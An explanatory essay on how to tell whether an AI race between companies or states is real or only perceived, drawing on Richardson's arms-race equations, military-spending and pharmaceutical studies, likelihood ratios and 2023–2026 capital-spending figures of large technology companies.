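# How to Tell a Real AI Race from a Perceived One

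## What makes a competition a race

"The AI race" usually refers to the competition among companies and governments to build and deploy the most capable AI systems. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and Trump has since announced that "whoever wins AI, wins". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote that line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and doubt its premise. They write that a story that the United States and China are racing has taken hold in America, but that it is "far from clear" that the two countries are.

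Misjudging whether a rival is racing can do harm in either direction. A government that sees a race has a reason to drop safeguards. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this pattern, in which officials and companies invoke the foreign rival to hold off rules at home. In the 2026 AI strategy of the US Department of War (the Pentagon), Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend. If the rival is not racing, the country has taken on those risks for nothing. But a government that mistakes a racing rival for an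 idle one may find out too late to catch up. Senator Chuck Schumer expressed a version of that fear when he said that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere" (also quoted in Arbel and Tokson).

### The counterfactual test

A real race is a competition in which at least two parties go faster, or accept more risk, because of the progress they expect from each other. The main difficulty is establishing that cause. The test is whether a party would go slower, or take fewer risks, if it thought its rival had stopped. Each party has to be tested separately, and the race is real if at least two meet the test. Fast progress on both sides is not enough to show that they do, and neither is a speech about winning.

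*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition. A party races to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, only if its work on advanced AI is driven mainly by the goal of getting there before others. Suppose a company would have built the same model without a rival, but three months later and with fuller safety tests. It is racing by the counterfactual definition, because the rival led it to build the model sooner and test it less, but not by the stricter one, because beating the rival is not its main motive. The counterfactual definition is more useful for gathering evidence, since outsiders can observe pace and testing but can only guess at motives.

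Their payoff tables also show a case that the counterfactual test misses. The first table gives the situation as supporters of racing see it. Each party gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other one races (only the order of the numbers matters). Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. A party with these payoffs would keep racing after its rival stopped, to get the 4 points. The answer to the counterfactual question is therefore no, even though the party is competing hard.

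Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that a race is more dangerous, and racing alone less rewarding, than supporters of racing think. They cut the payoff for a mutual race to 1 and the payoff for racing alone to 3. With these payoffs, a party gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Each party's choice therefore depends on what it believes about the other. Credible reassurance could end a race of this second kind, but it would do little about a party that wants to dominate whether or not anyone else is racing.

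We usually can't test what a competitor would do if its rival stopped, but in the 1940s a rival did stop. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that fear of a German atomic bomb was part of the reason for the American one. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls that this fear was his only reason for joining the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had given up on a bomb. He asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

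The project went on without Rotblat. Some colleagues told him they wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct, others hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. These details are one man's recollection some forty years later, but the project certainly continued. Rotblat had been racing Germany, but by the end of 1944 the project was continuing for other reasons, whatever had started it.

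That makes the test awkward to apply to institutions. Staff and leadership may give different answers. An effort that began as a race can also acquire other purposes and its own momentum, so a "no" in its third year is little evidence of what the answer would have been in its first.

### Other reasons to go fast

The main alternative to a race is parallel growth, in which rivals speed up together because they face the same opportunity, as two neighbouring farmers both harvest in August because the wheat is ripe. In AI, the opportunity might be cheaper chips, a better training method or a surge in investment. Every company able to use it expands, and would have done so without the others. This looks just like a race on a chart of spending, and telling the two apart takes statistical methods and some luck in finding events that affected only one rival.

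Even people who announce a race sometimes describe parallel growth. Hegseth wrote in a memo that the military race is driven by "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. The memo mentions keeping a lead over "our adversaries" but names none of them. Read literally, much of it is about an opportunity at home.

A party can also speed up because it learns something from a rival's success. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does extended work on a problem before answering. The company kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson use the episode to show how quickly knowledge leaks. It shows that DeepSeek's progress depended on OpenAI's, but not whether DeepSeek would have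 slowed down if OpenAI had shut down the day after the release.

In ordinary commercial rivalry, firms watch each other and respond with prices and features, and several can prosper at once. If one carmaker fails, the others sell more cars and release new models on roughly the same schedule. Arbel and Tokson think AI is this sort of market. Users switch between models based on cost and convenience, laboratories trade places on the leaderboards from month to month, and an American lead is valuable in the same way as a lead in any other industry. They argue that the race metaphor fails because AI has no finish line.

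The argument shows only that nobody can win for good if there is no finish line. Competitors could still be hurrying because of each other. The United States and the Soviet Union built warheads in response to each other for decades without a finish line, and a party can react strongly to a rival even when the prize turns out to be worth little.

A finish line affects how much a party will give up to be first. In AI, the finish line usually proposed is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2014, defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that only a prize of this kind gives an AI race a goal ("there is no GDP race", they write), but they question whether being first would secure it. The advantage may depend on the size of the lead, since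 a country whose AI is at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

The writer Dan Wang has similar doubts, which Sam Roggeveen quotes at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Wang argues that Chinese developers are behind but not by years, so they would probably follow an American breakthrough closely, just as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen adds that how much it matters to be first depends on the setting. Being first with the bomb could have decided the Second World War, but coming second or third mattered much less in the Cold War.

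If second place is nearly as good as first, a developer has little reason to skip a safety test to win. Rivalry and racing therefore differ in degree, and the measure of a race is how much extra speed or risk each party takes on because of the other.

### Two ways to be wrong

In a perceived race, at least one party hurries because it believes a rival is racing when the rival is not. The answer to the counterfactual question differs between the two sides, so evidence from the hurrying side alone cannot expose the mistake.

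The atomic bomb is again the best-documented case. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. On that account, the perceived race continued for more than a year after there was evidence against it.

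Germany's physicists made the opposite mistake. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes ten of them whom the Allies held at Farm Hall, an English manor, in 1945. They believed they were far ahead in nuclear research until they heard about Hiroshima. The two sources disagree about why Germany had no bomb, but under either explanation the physicists were wrong about their lead. The Federation credits a quiet consensus among German scientists to play down the possibility, while Bernstein and Cassidy regard a version of that story as self-serving and invented by the prisoners after the news.

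In the table below, "B is racing" means that B goes faster or accepts more risk because of the progress it expects from A.

| | B is racing | B is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A believes B is racing** | A sees the race correctly: the United States and the Soviet Union heading for the Moon in the 1960s | A sees a race that is absent: the United States hurrying against a German bomb in 1944 |
| **A does not believe B is racing** | A misses a race that is present: German physicists before Hiroshima | A is right that there is no race: British atomic scientists after the summer of 1943 |

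A missed race is not yet fully a real race, because only B is reacting, but it can become one once A notices. A's mistaken belief that B is racing can also start a real race, if A's hurry alarms B into joining.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the rhetoric of a race reflected real shifts, such as companies competing for a limited pool of researchers and China announcing ambitions for global leadership. But they also considered the rhetoric dangerous in itself, separately from the corner-cutting and conflict that an actual race could bring. A commentary in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) went further, arguing that the real danger for each country was that "the perception of a race" would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

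### The runners, the prize and the period

The claim "there is an AI race" is too vague to test without specifying who is competing, for what, and over what period. People who make it may have any of three quite different contests in mind.

The first race is among companies, most of them American. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the US–China race for dominance largely a fiction, and says the real race to AGI is the one these companies are running "against each other". The competitors are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signs that competition is leading a developer to test less, or to loosen its own rules, can be looked for in its safety framework and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a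 model needs before the company trains it further, uses it or releases it. A system card reports a model's tests and risks; OpenAI published one for its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026.

The second candidate is a contest between the United States and China for AGI. It is disputed whether China is trying to win. Definitions of AGI also vary. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defined it as matching the most competent humans in all cognitive domains, but a year later their definition with Rendall covered only most cognitive tasks.

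American officials have partly shifted their goal from AGI to global market share. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* calls for driving the adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Rendall and colleagues take Washington's repeated loosening of controls on chip exports to China as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. That is a fair reading if the goal is to reach AGI first, since the chips help China get there, but if the goal is market share, selling chips to China is a way to compete for it.

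Armed forces adopting AI are the third set of competitors, and they do not need AGI. In his memo, Hegseth asks for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) summarizes the premise as a belief that whichever side "learns and fields the fastest wins".

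Any of these could be real while the others are not. OpenAI might rush a release because of Google while the Chinese government pursues something else entirely, and two armies might hurry to deploy existing models with neither state attempting AGI. So proof that American companies are racing each other is not evidence that the Chinese government is racing, though using the phrase "AI race" for both makes it easy to infer one from the other.

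The period matters because the answer can change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that nobody was yet in a race to AGI. They reasoned that, at the time, governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many top models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download them. In October 2026, with Rendall, they made the narrower claim that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

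## How to tell a reaction to a rival from parallel growth

Outsiders can look for a reaction effect, the change in one party's effort caused by a change in its rival's effort. They usually can't get a reliable answer by asking a developer what it would do if its rivals stopped. Economists and political scientists have spent decades trying to measure these effects between hostile states, and they still disagree about most cases, even with much longer records than anyone has for AI companies.

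### Richardson's equations

Much of that work goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to write down the causes of war as equations. His arms race model became widely known only in 1960, after his death. It follows the arms of two countries over time, with x for A's level and y for B's:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

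In the first equation, dx/dt is the speed at which A's arms are growing. The term ky is A's reaction to B. The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and k sets how strongly A reacts. The term −ax is what Richardson called fatigue. Arms are a burden, so the more A has, the slower it adds to them. The constant g is grievance, a standing hostility or ambition that would make A arm even if B had no arms. In the second equation, l, b and h are B's reaction, fatigue and grievance.

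A race needs both k and l above zero. If both are zero, each country is arming for its own reasons, even if their totals look similar. If k is positive and l is zero, A is reacting to a rival that isn't reacting to A, which is one form a perceived race can take. But k can also be zero in a perceived race, because A may be reacting to arms it wrongly believes its rival has. For instance, a comparison of American and German work on the bomb in 1944 would have shown no reaction, because the Americans still feared a German bomb after the German effort had ended.

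Two countries can react to each other and still settle at stable levels of arms. Suppose a and b are both 1 and g and h are both 10. Without any reaction, each country settles at 10 units of arms. With k and l at 0.5, each settles at 20, so half of the arms on each side are there because of the other side. Arms grow without limit only when kl is larger than ab. Spending can therefore be flat during a real race, and steep growth doesn't prove that there is one.

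Governments occasionally announce how they will react to a rival. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so a rival could estimate how Britain would respond to its new battleships. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives this as a historical case that fits Richardson's equations, but complains that Richardson never defined the variables x and y, which might be budgets, warships, the accuracy of missiles or even feelings of hostility. The fatigue term could be bureaucratic slowness or the speed at which a country moves towards its own target. This vagueness makes the model easy to apply to AI, where x could be spending on chips or the number of researchers, but also hard to refute. Richardson himself was modest about the model, and wrote that the equations describe "what people would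 do if they did not stop to think".

### Why matching curves prove little

Richardson tried the model on the military spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. Their spending grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, as the equations predict when reactions are strong, and he took that as support. But Smith points out that exponential growth could just as well have come from inside each country, for example from a military-industrial lobby that wins a larger budget every year. Both sides could also have been responding to a third country. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different causes would produce the same data, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help to choose between them.

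Parallel growth and reaction to a rival can produce the same spending figures. In an invented example, two firms each spend 100 on AI research in the first year. If they grow in parallel, each ignores the other and multiplies its spending by 1.5 every year, which gives 100, 150 and 225. If they react to each other, each spends half of its own previous year's figure plus all of its rival's. That gives the same series, because the second year is 50 + 100 = 150 and the third is 75 + 150 = 225.

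The two series stay identical as long as nothing disturbs them. Other rules fit too, such as each side spending all of its own last figure plus half of its rival's. Any weights on the two figures that add up to 1.5 will fit, so an analyst would learn no more about the reaction from a century of these figures than from three years of them. In Richardson's terms, k might be 1, 0.5 or zero.

Real rivals are never this symmetrical, and a statistician can use the differences between them. But many influences on military budgets have nothing to do with a particular enemy. The peace researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch sorted the proposed explanations for arms purchases into four levels, and only one includes reactions to a rival, along with relations to allies. The others cover domestic interest groups, features of the country itself (such as leading an alliance) and conditions that affect everyone,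 such as an economic upswing or a new technology. Dieter Senghaas, who studied how weapons systems come about, called the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Rising AI investment may likewise have causes other than reactions to a rival.

### One-sided shocks

To tell the two rules apart, we can look for a one-sided shock, an event that speeds up or slows down one rival without changing the other's own circumstances. Suppose a court order halves B's spending in the second year, from 150 to 75, and expires a year later. The two rules now give different results.

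| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A under parallel growth | 100 | 150 | 225 | 337.5 |
| A under reaction | 100 | 150 | 150 | 262.5 |
| B under parallel growth | 100 | 75 | 112.5 | 168.75 |
| B under reaction | 100 | 75 | 187.5 | 243.75 |

Under parallel growth, A still raises its spending to 225 after B's cut. Under reaction, it spends 75 + 75 = 150, a third less. B also recovers faster if it is reacting to A, more than doubling its spending in the year after the cut because A is still at 150 and B wants to catch up. If B is growing independently, it resumes its usual 50% a year from the lower base and never closes the gap.

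Few real events provide such a clean test. A has to know about B's setback, which excludes most setbacks inside a secretive company, and A has to be free to change its plans. A firm that has signed a three-year contract for a data centre may keep spending even if it would rather stop. A firm that saw the court order coming may have adjusted its plans the year before, in which case they won't change on the day of the order.

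It is even harder to be sure that a shock affects only one rival. If B's engineers and customers move to A, A may expand because it has more staff and revenue, and that expansion can hide any slowdown in response to B's setback. If B cut its budget because its method had failed, A might cut too because it learned that the method doesn't work. An outsider could easily think A slowed down because it felt less pressure from B. A court order or a fire at B is better evidence than a failed experiment, since A learns little from either about whether the research was a good idea.

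How A responds to a setback at B is evidence mainly about A. If A eases off, it was probably reacting to B, but B may not have been reacting to A at all. Establishing that the race is real requires seeing how B responds to a setback at A, or finding other evidence of what drives B.

### The reaction can run either way

In the example, A spends less when B does, but a real firm might spend more. Suppose A is so far behind that it has given up on the most advanced models and turned to selling cheaper ones. B's setback could then bring A back into the contest and raise its spending. A firm that is slightly ahead might relax when its rival has a setback, or it might see a chance to make its lead permanent. A firm that pursues that chance is like the one in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first payoff table, for which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

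So the sign of k isn't fixed, and it may change as the gap between two rivals widens or narrows. The average reaction can be zero even when one firm speeds up sharply and another drops out. A researcher should therefore write down the expected direction before looking at the figures, because otherwise any change after a shock will count as a reaction.

The best direct evidence on this comes from a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Participants played in pairs, each choosing Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but each Unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. That chance could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds,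 and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

The researchers registered two predictions beforehand, and both failed. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and a separate measure of each person's taste for risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, players tended to copy their opponent. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round.

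The evidence on position is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead seems to have made little difference. No group played without an opponent, so the experiment can show people reacting within a race but not how much risk they would have taken outside one.

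### What decades of military data have shown

Greece and Turkey look like an easy case for finding a reaction. They are NATO allies who dispute Cyprus and the waters and airspace of the Aegean, among other things, and their navies came close to fighting in August 2020. In *The Greek-Turkish rivalry*, Karamanis and Kechrinioti (2023) used annual figures from 1960 to 2020 to measure each country's arms by military spending, an accumulated stock of past spending, spending per member of the armed forces, and spending as a share of GDP. They used a vector autoregression, which predicts each country's figure from the past figures of both, to test whether a higher-than-predicted figure in one country is followed by a rise in the other's over the next few years.

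They found that a surprise rise in either country's spending had no clear effect on the other's. A Greek rise was followed by higher Greek spending for about five years, and a Turkish one by higher Turkish spending for four. After ten years, surprises in one country explained less than a tenth of the prediction error for the other on nearly every measure. The exception was Turkey's stock of arms, where Greek surprises explained 16%, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. Splitting the period at Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, or in the early 1990s, did not change the overall result. The published version, Kechrinioti and Karamanis (2025), in *The Greek-Turkish Rivalry*, reports the same result.

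That result is less conclusive than it sounds. A "shock" in this method is any change in spending that the equations didn't predict, and a Greek election or a bookkeeping change could cause one as easily as a new fleet. The method also starts by assuming that each country's spending follows its own past and doesn't depend on the rival's, and the researchers gave this assumption a lot of weight. With only about sixty annual figures, the method could miss a modest reaction.

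Of the fifteen earlier studies of Greece and Turkey that Karamanis and Kechrinioti sort by result, six confirm an arms race, three partly confirm one and six reject it. The studies cover different years and use different techniques, and those choices seem to affect the results a great deal. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that the two countries' spending moved together over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's equations describe. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, dropped the equations and modelled the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country picks a high or low level of spending. They found the data consistent with each country choosing independently.

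The history is at least as informative as the regressions. In 1985 Greece officially named Turkey as a principal threat to its security. Yet from about then until the mid-1990s Greek spending stayed almost flat while Turkey's kept rising, partly because Greece was trying to bring its public finances under control. Naming a rival in official doctrine therefore doesn't mean a government will keep up with that rival's spending. The financial crisis of 2009, which was close to a one-sided shock, hit the Greek defence budget hard, but Turkey went on increasing its spending. If Turkey had been arming mainly against Greece, we would expect it to have eased off then. But Turkey was also fighting Kurdish separatists and had Syria and Iraq on its borders, so its continued increases are only moderate evidence that it was not reacting to Greece at all.

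India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which researchers have repeatedly found what Richardson described. Smith finds better evidence of a stable reaction for this pair, using military spending in constant dollars from 1962 to 1997. After 1997 the relationship seems to have broken down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. One possible reason is that each side began to rely on warheads and missiles to deter the other, so matching tanks and aircraft mattered less. The competition may then have shifted to areas that total spending doesn't capture. A breakdown in the statistical relationship therefore doesn't prove that a race has ended. Even the earlier evidence is open to dispute. In 1994 the political scientist Ido Oren took account of the level of hostility between the two countries, and the apparent race disappeared.

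Pairs of countries give short records, so other researchers have pooled data from many countries. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. For each country, they added up the military spending of its rivals, the states they classed as hostile to it. For 103 of the countries, they also added up the spending of all the states that affect its security, mostly neighbours, whether hostile or not. They estimated how each country's military burden moved with each total, allowing for its income, population, wars and degree of democracy.

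When neighbours' spending rose by 10%, a country's own burden rose by about 1.2%. Those neighbours included its rivals, and a 10% rise in rivals' spending added, on average, less than 0.1% to the response, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This looks much more like parallel growth than like a set of arms races. Dunne and colleagues suggest that countries may be copying the latest equipment of those around them, or facing the same regional dangers. The two Iraq crises, for instance, coincided with higher burdens across the Middle East.

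Countries varied widely around this average, however. When the researchers let each of 35 countries have its own reaction to its rivals, eight reactions were positive and significant, five were negative and significant, and the other 22 were too uncertain to classify. Turkey's was positive, contrary to the later result for Turkey and Greece, though the spending total for Turkey's rivals included possible rivals other than Greece. Pakistan's was negative. Among the poorest countries as a group, rivals' spending did have a clear effect. An earlier study by two of the same researchers, using American government data instead of data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, had found a strong effect of rivals in the whole sample. The answer therefore depended partly on the source of the military spending estimates.

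Smith, who has worked on several of these studies, concluded in 2020 that the literature offers only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's kind. Even for the United States and the Soviet Union, the results are ambiguous and depend on how the researcher sets up the equations. Every test depends on choices such as the measure, the time lag and the exchange rate, so a failed test might mean that there is no reaction or that the researcher picked the wrong lag. With so many choices, a researcher can also keep trying combinations until one agrees with what they already believed.

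An equation with a fixed k will miss even strong reactions if they change over time, so its failure to find a reaction does not show that arms races are a myth. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, argue that theory gives good reason to expect such changes, and that studying two countries in isolation leaves out too much of their surroundings. Failing to find a steady reaction in AI investment figures is therefore fairly weak evidence against a race, since the same test often finds none between hostile neighbours with sixty years of spending data. It is more promising to look at particular episodes in which one side's position changed and see what the other side did next.

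### A test among drug companies

Unlike states, companies sometimes let researchers see their internal records. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) uses such records from ten major pharmaceutical firms, covering more than 17 years. Drug research was then a standard example of a race. The first firm to find a drug can patent it, so in theory the winner takes all, every firm has to match its rivals' research spending, and the industry spends too much.

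The test was possible because the records broke down each firm's spending by research programme. A company's total research budget mixes dozens of projects, and two totals may rise together because the whole industry is doing well. If firms are racing, one firm's spending on a particular line of research should follow its competitors' spending on the same line. Cockburn and Henderson looked for this pattern in levels of spending, in year-to-year changes, and in "news" about investment, a measure meant to capture firms' adjustments as they made them. They also allowed for technological opportunity, since a scientific advance that makes a disease easier to treat will attract investment from every firm that works on it.

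The study found very little sign of racing. Spending levels were only weakly correlated across firms, and this correlation did not hold up after allowing for opportunity. Neither the year-to-year changes nor the news was correlated across firms, although earlier studies had found a correlation in the changes. The best predictor of a firm's spending on a programme was its own past spending on it. This is consistent with firms having different strengths and finding it costly to change course.

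Firms also did better research when their rivals did. If the winner had really taken all, the opposite should have happened, because a rival's discovery would have left less for everyone else to find. Cockburn and Henderson read the result as knowledge spilling over from one company to another. Something similar happened in AI when competitors learned from OpenAI's first reasoning model that the approach worked.

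Two economists obtained detailed spending figures from an industry that people routinely described as a race, and they found no tit-for-tat spending. They don't claim that the firms ignored each other. Theories of strategic competition predict almost any pattern of spending, depending on the payoffs and on what each firm knows, so weak correlations can't exclude strategy. The spending data were also confidential, and a company can't match spending it can't see, though its managers might have been watching rivals' patents and clinical trials closely. Even so, people who infer an AI race from the size of the prize are relying on an argument that failed in this industry.

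### How much a sign should count

If no single test is decisive, it helps to say how far each piece of evidence should move an undecided reader. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a sign if there is a race divided by the probability of seeing it if there is only parallel growth. Multiplying the reader's earlier odds of a race by this ratio gives the new odds.

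Suppose, for illustration, that two developers' investment would match with probability 0.9 in a race and 0.8 under parallel growth. Someone who began with even odds and then saw matched investment should put the odds of a race at 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.125 to 1, which is a probability of about 53%. The evidence barely changes the estimate because matched investment is almost as likely under parallel growth as in a race.

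Suppose one developer slows down after an outside event slows its rival. Even in a race, this might happen only half the time, since the firm could be bound by contracts or try to extend its lead. Under parallel growth, it would happen only by coincidence, with a probability of perhaps 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5, which raises the odds of a race from 1.125 to about 5.6, a probability of about 85%. Because this sign is rare under parallel growth, it can be much stronger evidence of a race than a sign that races nearly always produce.

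If the firm does not ease off, that is evidence against a race, though weaker than the evidence for one if it does. The probability of carrying on as before is 0.5 if there is a race and 0.9 if there is not, so the odds of a race fall from 1.125 to about 0.6, a probability of 38%. The 85% also depends heavily on the assumed 0.1 probability that a firm cuts back by coincidence. If firms trim their plans for reasons of their own a quarter of the time, the ratio is only 2 and the probability of a race is 69%. Checking how often the same firm cut back in ordinary years, when nothing had happened to its rivals, would therefore be useful.

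The calculation compares only two explanations and leaves out a third, a perceived race. The firm that eased off would have behaved the same way if it had wrongly believed its rival was racing, so part of the 85% should be assigned to that third explanation.

Multiplying ratios is also valid only when the signs are independent under each explanation, so that knowing one doesn't make another more likely. Signs of an AI race seldom meet this condition. Suppose someone starts at even odds, collects ten charts that each show two developers' spending rising together, and multiplies by 1.125 for each. The odds rise to about 3.2, or 76%. If all ten charts record the same investment boom, the evidence supports only about 53%, because anyone who had seen the first chart would have expected the other nine whether or not there was a race. The same problem arises when ten executives call AI a race in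 the same month after reading the same news story.

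## Whether companies match each other's investment

Public companies in the United States report every quarter how much they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. At the largest technology companies, most of this capital spending now goes into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a break in the pattern of their spending from 2023 and calls it "the opening of an AI infrastructure race".

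### What to collect

Quarterly spending is the easiest figure to get, but it reflects decisions managers may have made a year or more earlier. Guidance, a company's forecast of annual spending for its investors, is closer in time to the decision, so a researcher should record the date and size of every change in it. Rented computing power should be recorded separately, because much of it never appears as capital spending. Alphabet, for example, agreed in 2026 to rent AI chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026). Pay offers to AI researchers can change within days, but companies seldom publish them.

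A full record would also cover Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Chinese budgets are much smaller, though, so if the American companies are matching anyone's budgets, they are matching each other's. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, while Amazon spent $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, the four above plus Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

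The table gives capital spending in billions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance in October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | about 50 | 78 | 128 | about 220 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| Total | about 150 | 245 | 410 | 720–740 |

The 2024 and 2025 figures for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and Alphabet's 2023 figure, come from the companies' accounts (2026). Microsoft's figures, and Meta's for 2023, are calculated from the growth rates in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Amazon's 2023 figure is rougher. It is calculated by subtracting the other three companies' figures from the $154 billion total in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, assuming that Vanguard counted the same four companies. Fitzgerald compiled the 2026 guidance.

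All four companies increased their spending every year after 2023, but at different rates. Microsoft's growth slowed from 83% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, and its 2026 guidance implies about 44%. Alphabet's growth rose from 63% to 74% over the same two years, and it plans to more than double its spending in 2026. Anyone who claims that the companies match each other's investment has to explain this difference.

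### Who moved first

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft, its main partner, raised capital spending by 45% in 2023, while Meta and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), cut theirs. Google's management declared an internal "code red" over ChatGPT, but according to Platformonomics, more than a year passed before Google's building work sped up noticeably. In 2024, Microsoft, Meta, AWS and Google all spent much more.

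Three companies may have been chasing a fourth. But ChatGPT also showed every company at once that people wanted this kind of product, so they may all have been responding to the same opportunity, with Microsoft learning of it first.

The order of investment announcements in 2026 is weak evidence that companies were trying to outspend each other, because they all report within a few weeks of each other every quarter and the order mostly follows the reporting calendar. Meta began on 28 January with guidance of $115–135 billion. By 6 February Alphabet had announced $175–185 billion and Amazon about $200 billion. Alphabet and Meta both raised their ranges in the spring. In July Alphabet raised its range again, to $195–205 billion, and Amazon went up to $220 billion. FactSet (2026) also attributes part of the increase to more expensive components, especially memory chips. Higher component prices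 raise every company's budget at about the same time, even if none of them buys more computers.

A better test would be to check whether a company raises its guidance by more after a rival's guidance has surprised analysts, controlling for component prices and the company's own sales. But four companies reporting four times a year provide few observations.

Microsoft came closest to a one-sided shock in late 2024, when it slowed its data-centre building, gave up leases on sites with gigawatts of power, and told investors that its spending growth would slow. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. The other three companies each increased their spending by at least 65% in 2025. This is weak evidence against a reaction to Microsoft, because the pause was short and nobody outside Microsoft seems sure why it happened. Microsoft was also renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time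 to make it non-exclusive, so its rivals may have expected to gain a very large customer.

### Customers waiting for capacity

Demand explains much of the spending. In July 2026 Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company was still short of capacity, as it had been for several quarters. CBINEWS reports that Google's cloud revenue had risen 64% in a year and that its unfilled orders stood at $514 billion. Amazon reports that AWS grew 36.7% in the second quarter, its fastest growth in 18 quarters. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48% in the third quarter.

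A cloud company in this position would want to build regardless of what its rivals did. If a rival closed, its customers would look for capacity elsewhere, and the remaining companies would probably build more. Under the counterfactual test, a racing company would do the opposite and build less.

Capital spending at the four companies and Oracle has still grown more than twice as fast as revenue since 2021, according to Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue*. But this gap doesn't refute the demand explanation, because the revenue figures include advertising and online shopping, and companies have to build data centres before they can rent them out.

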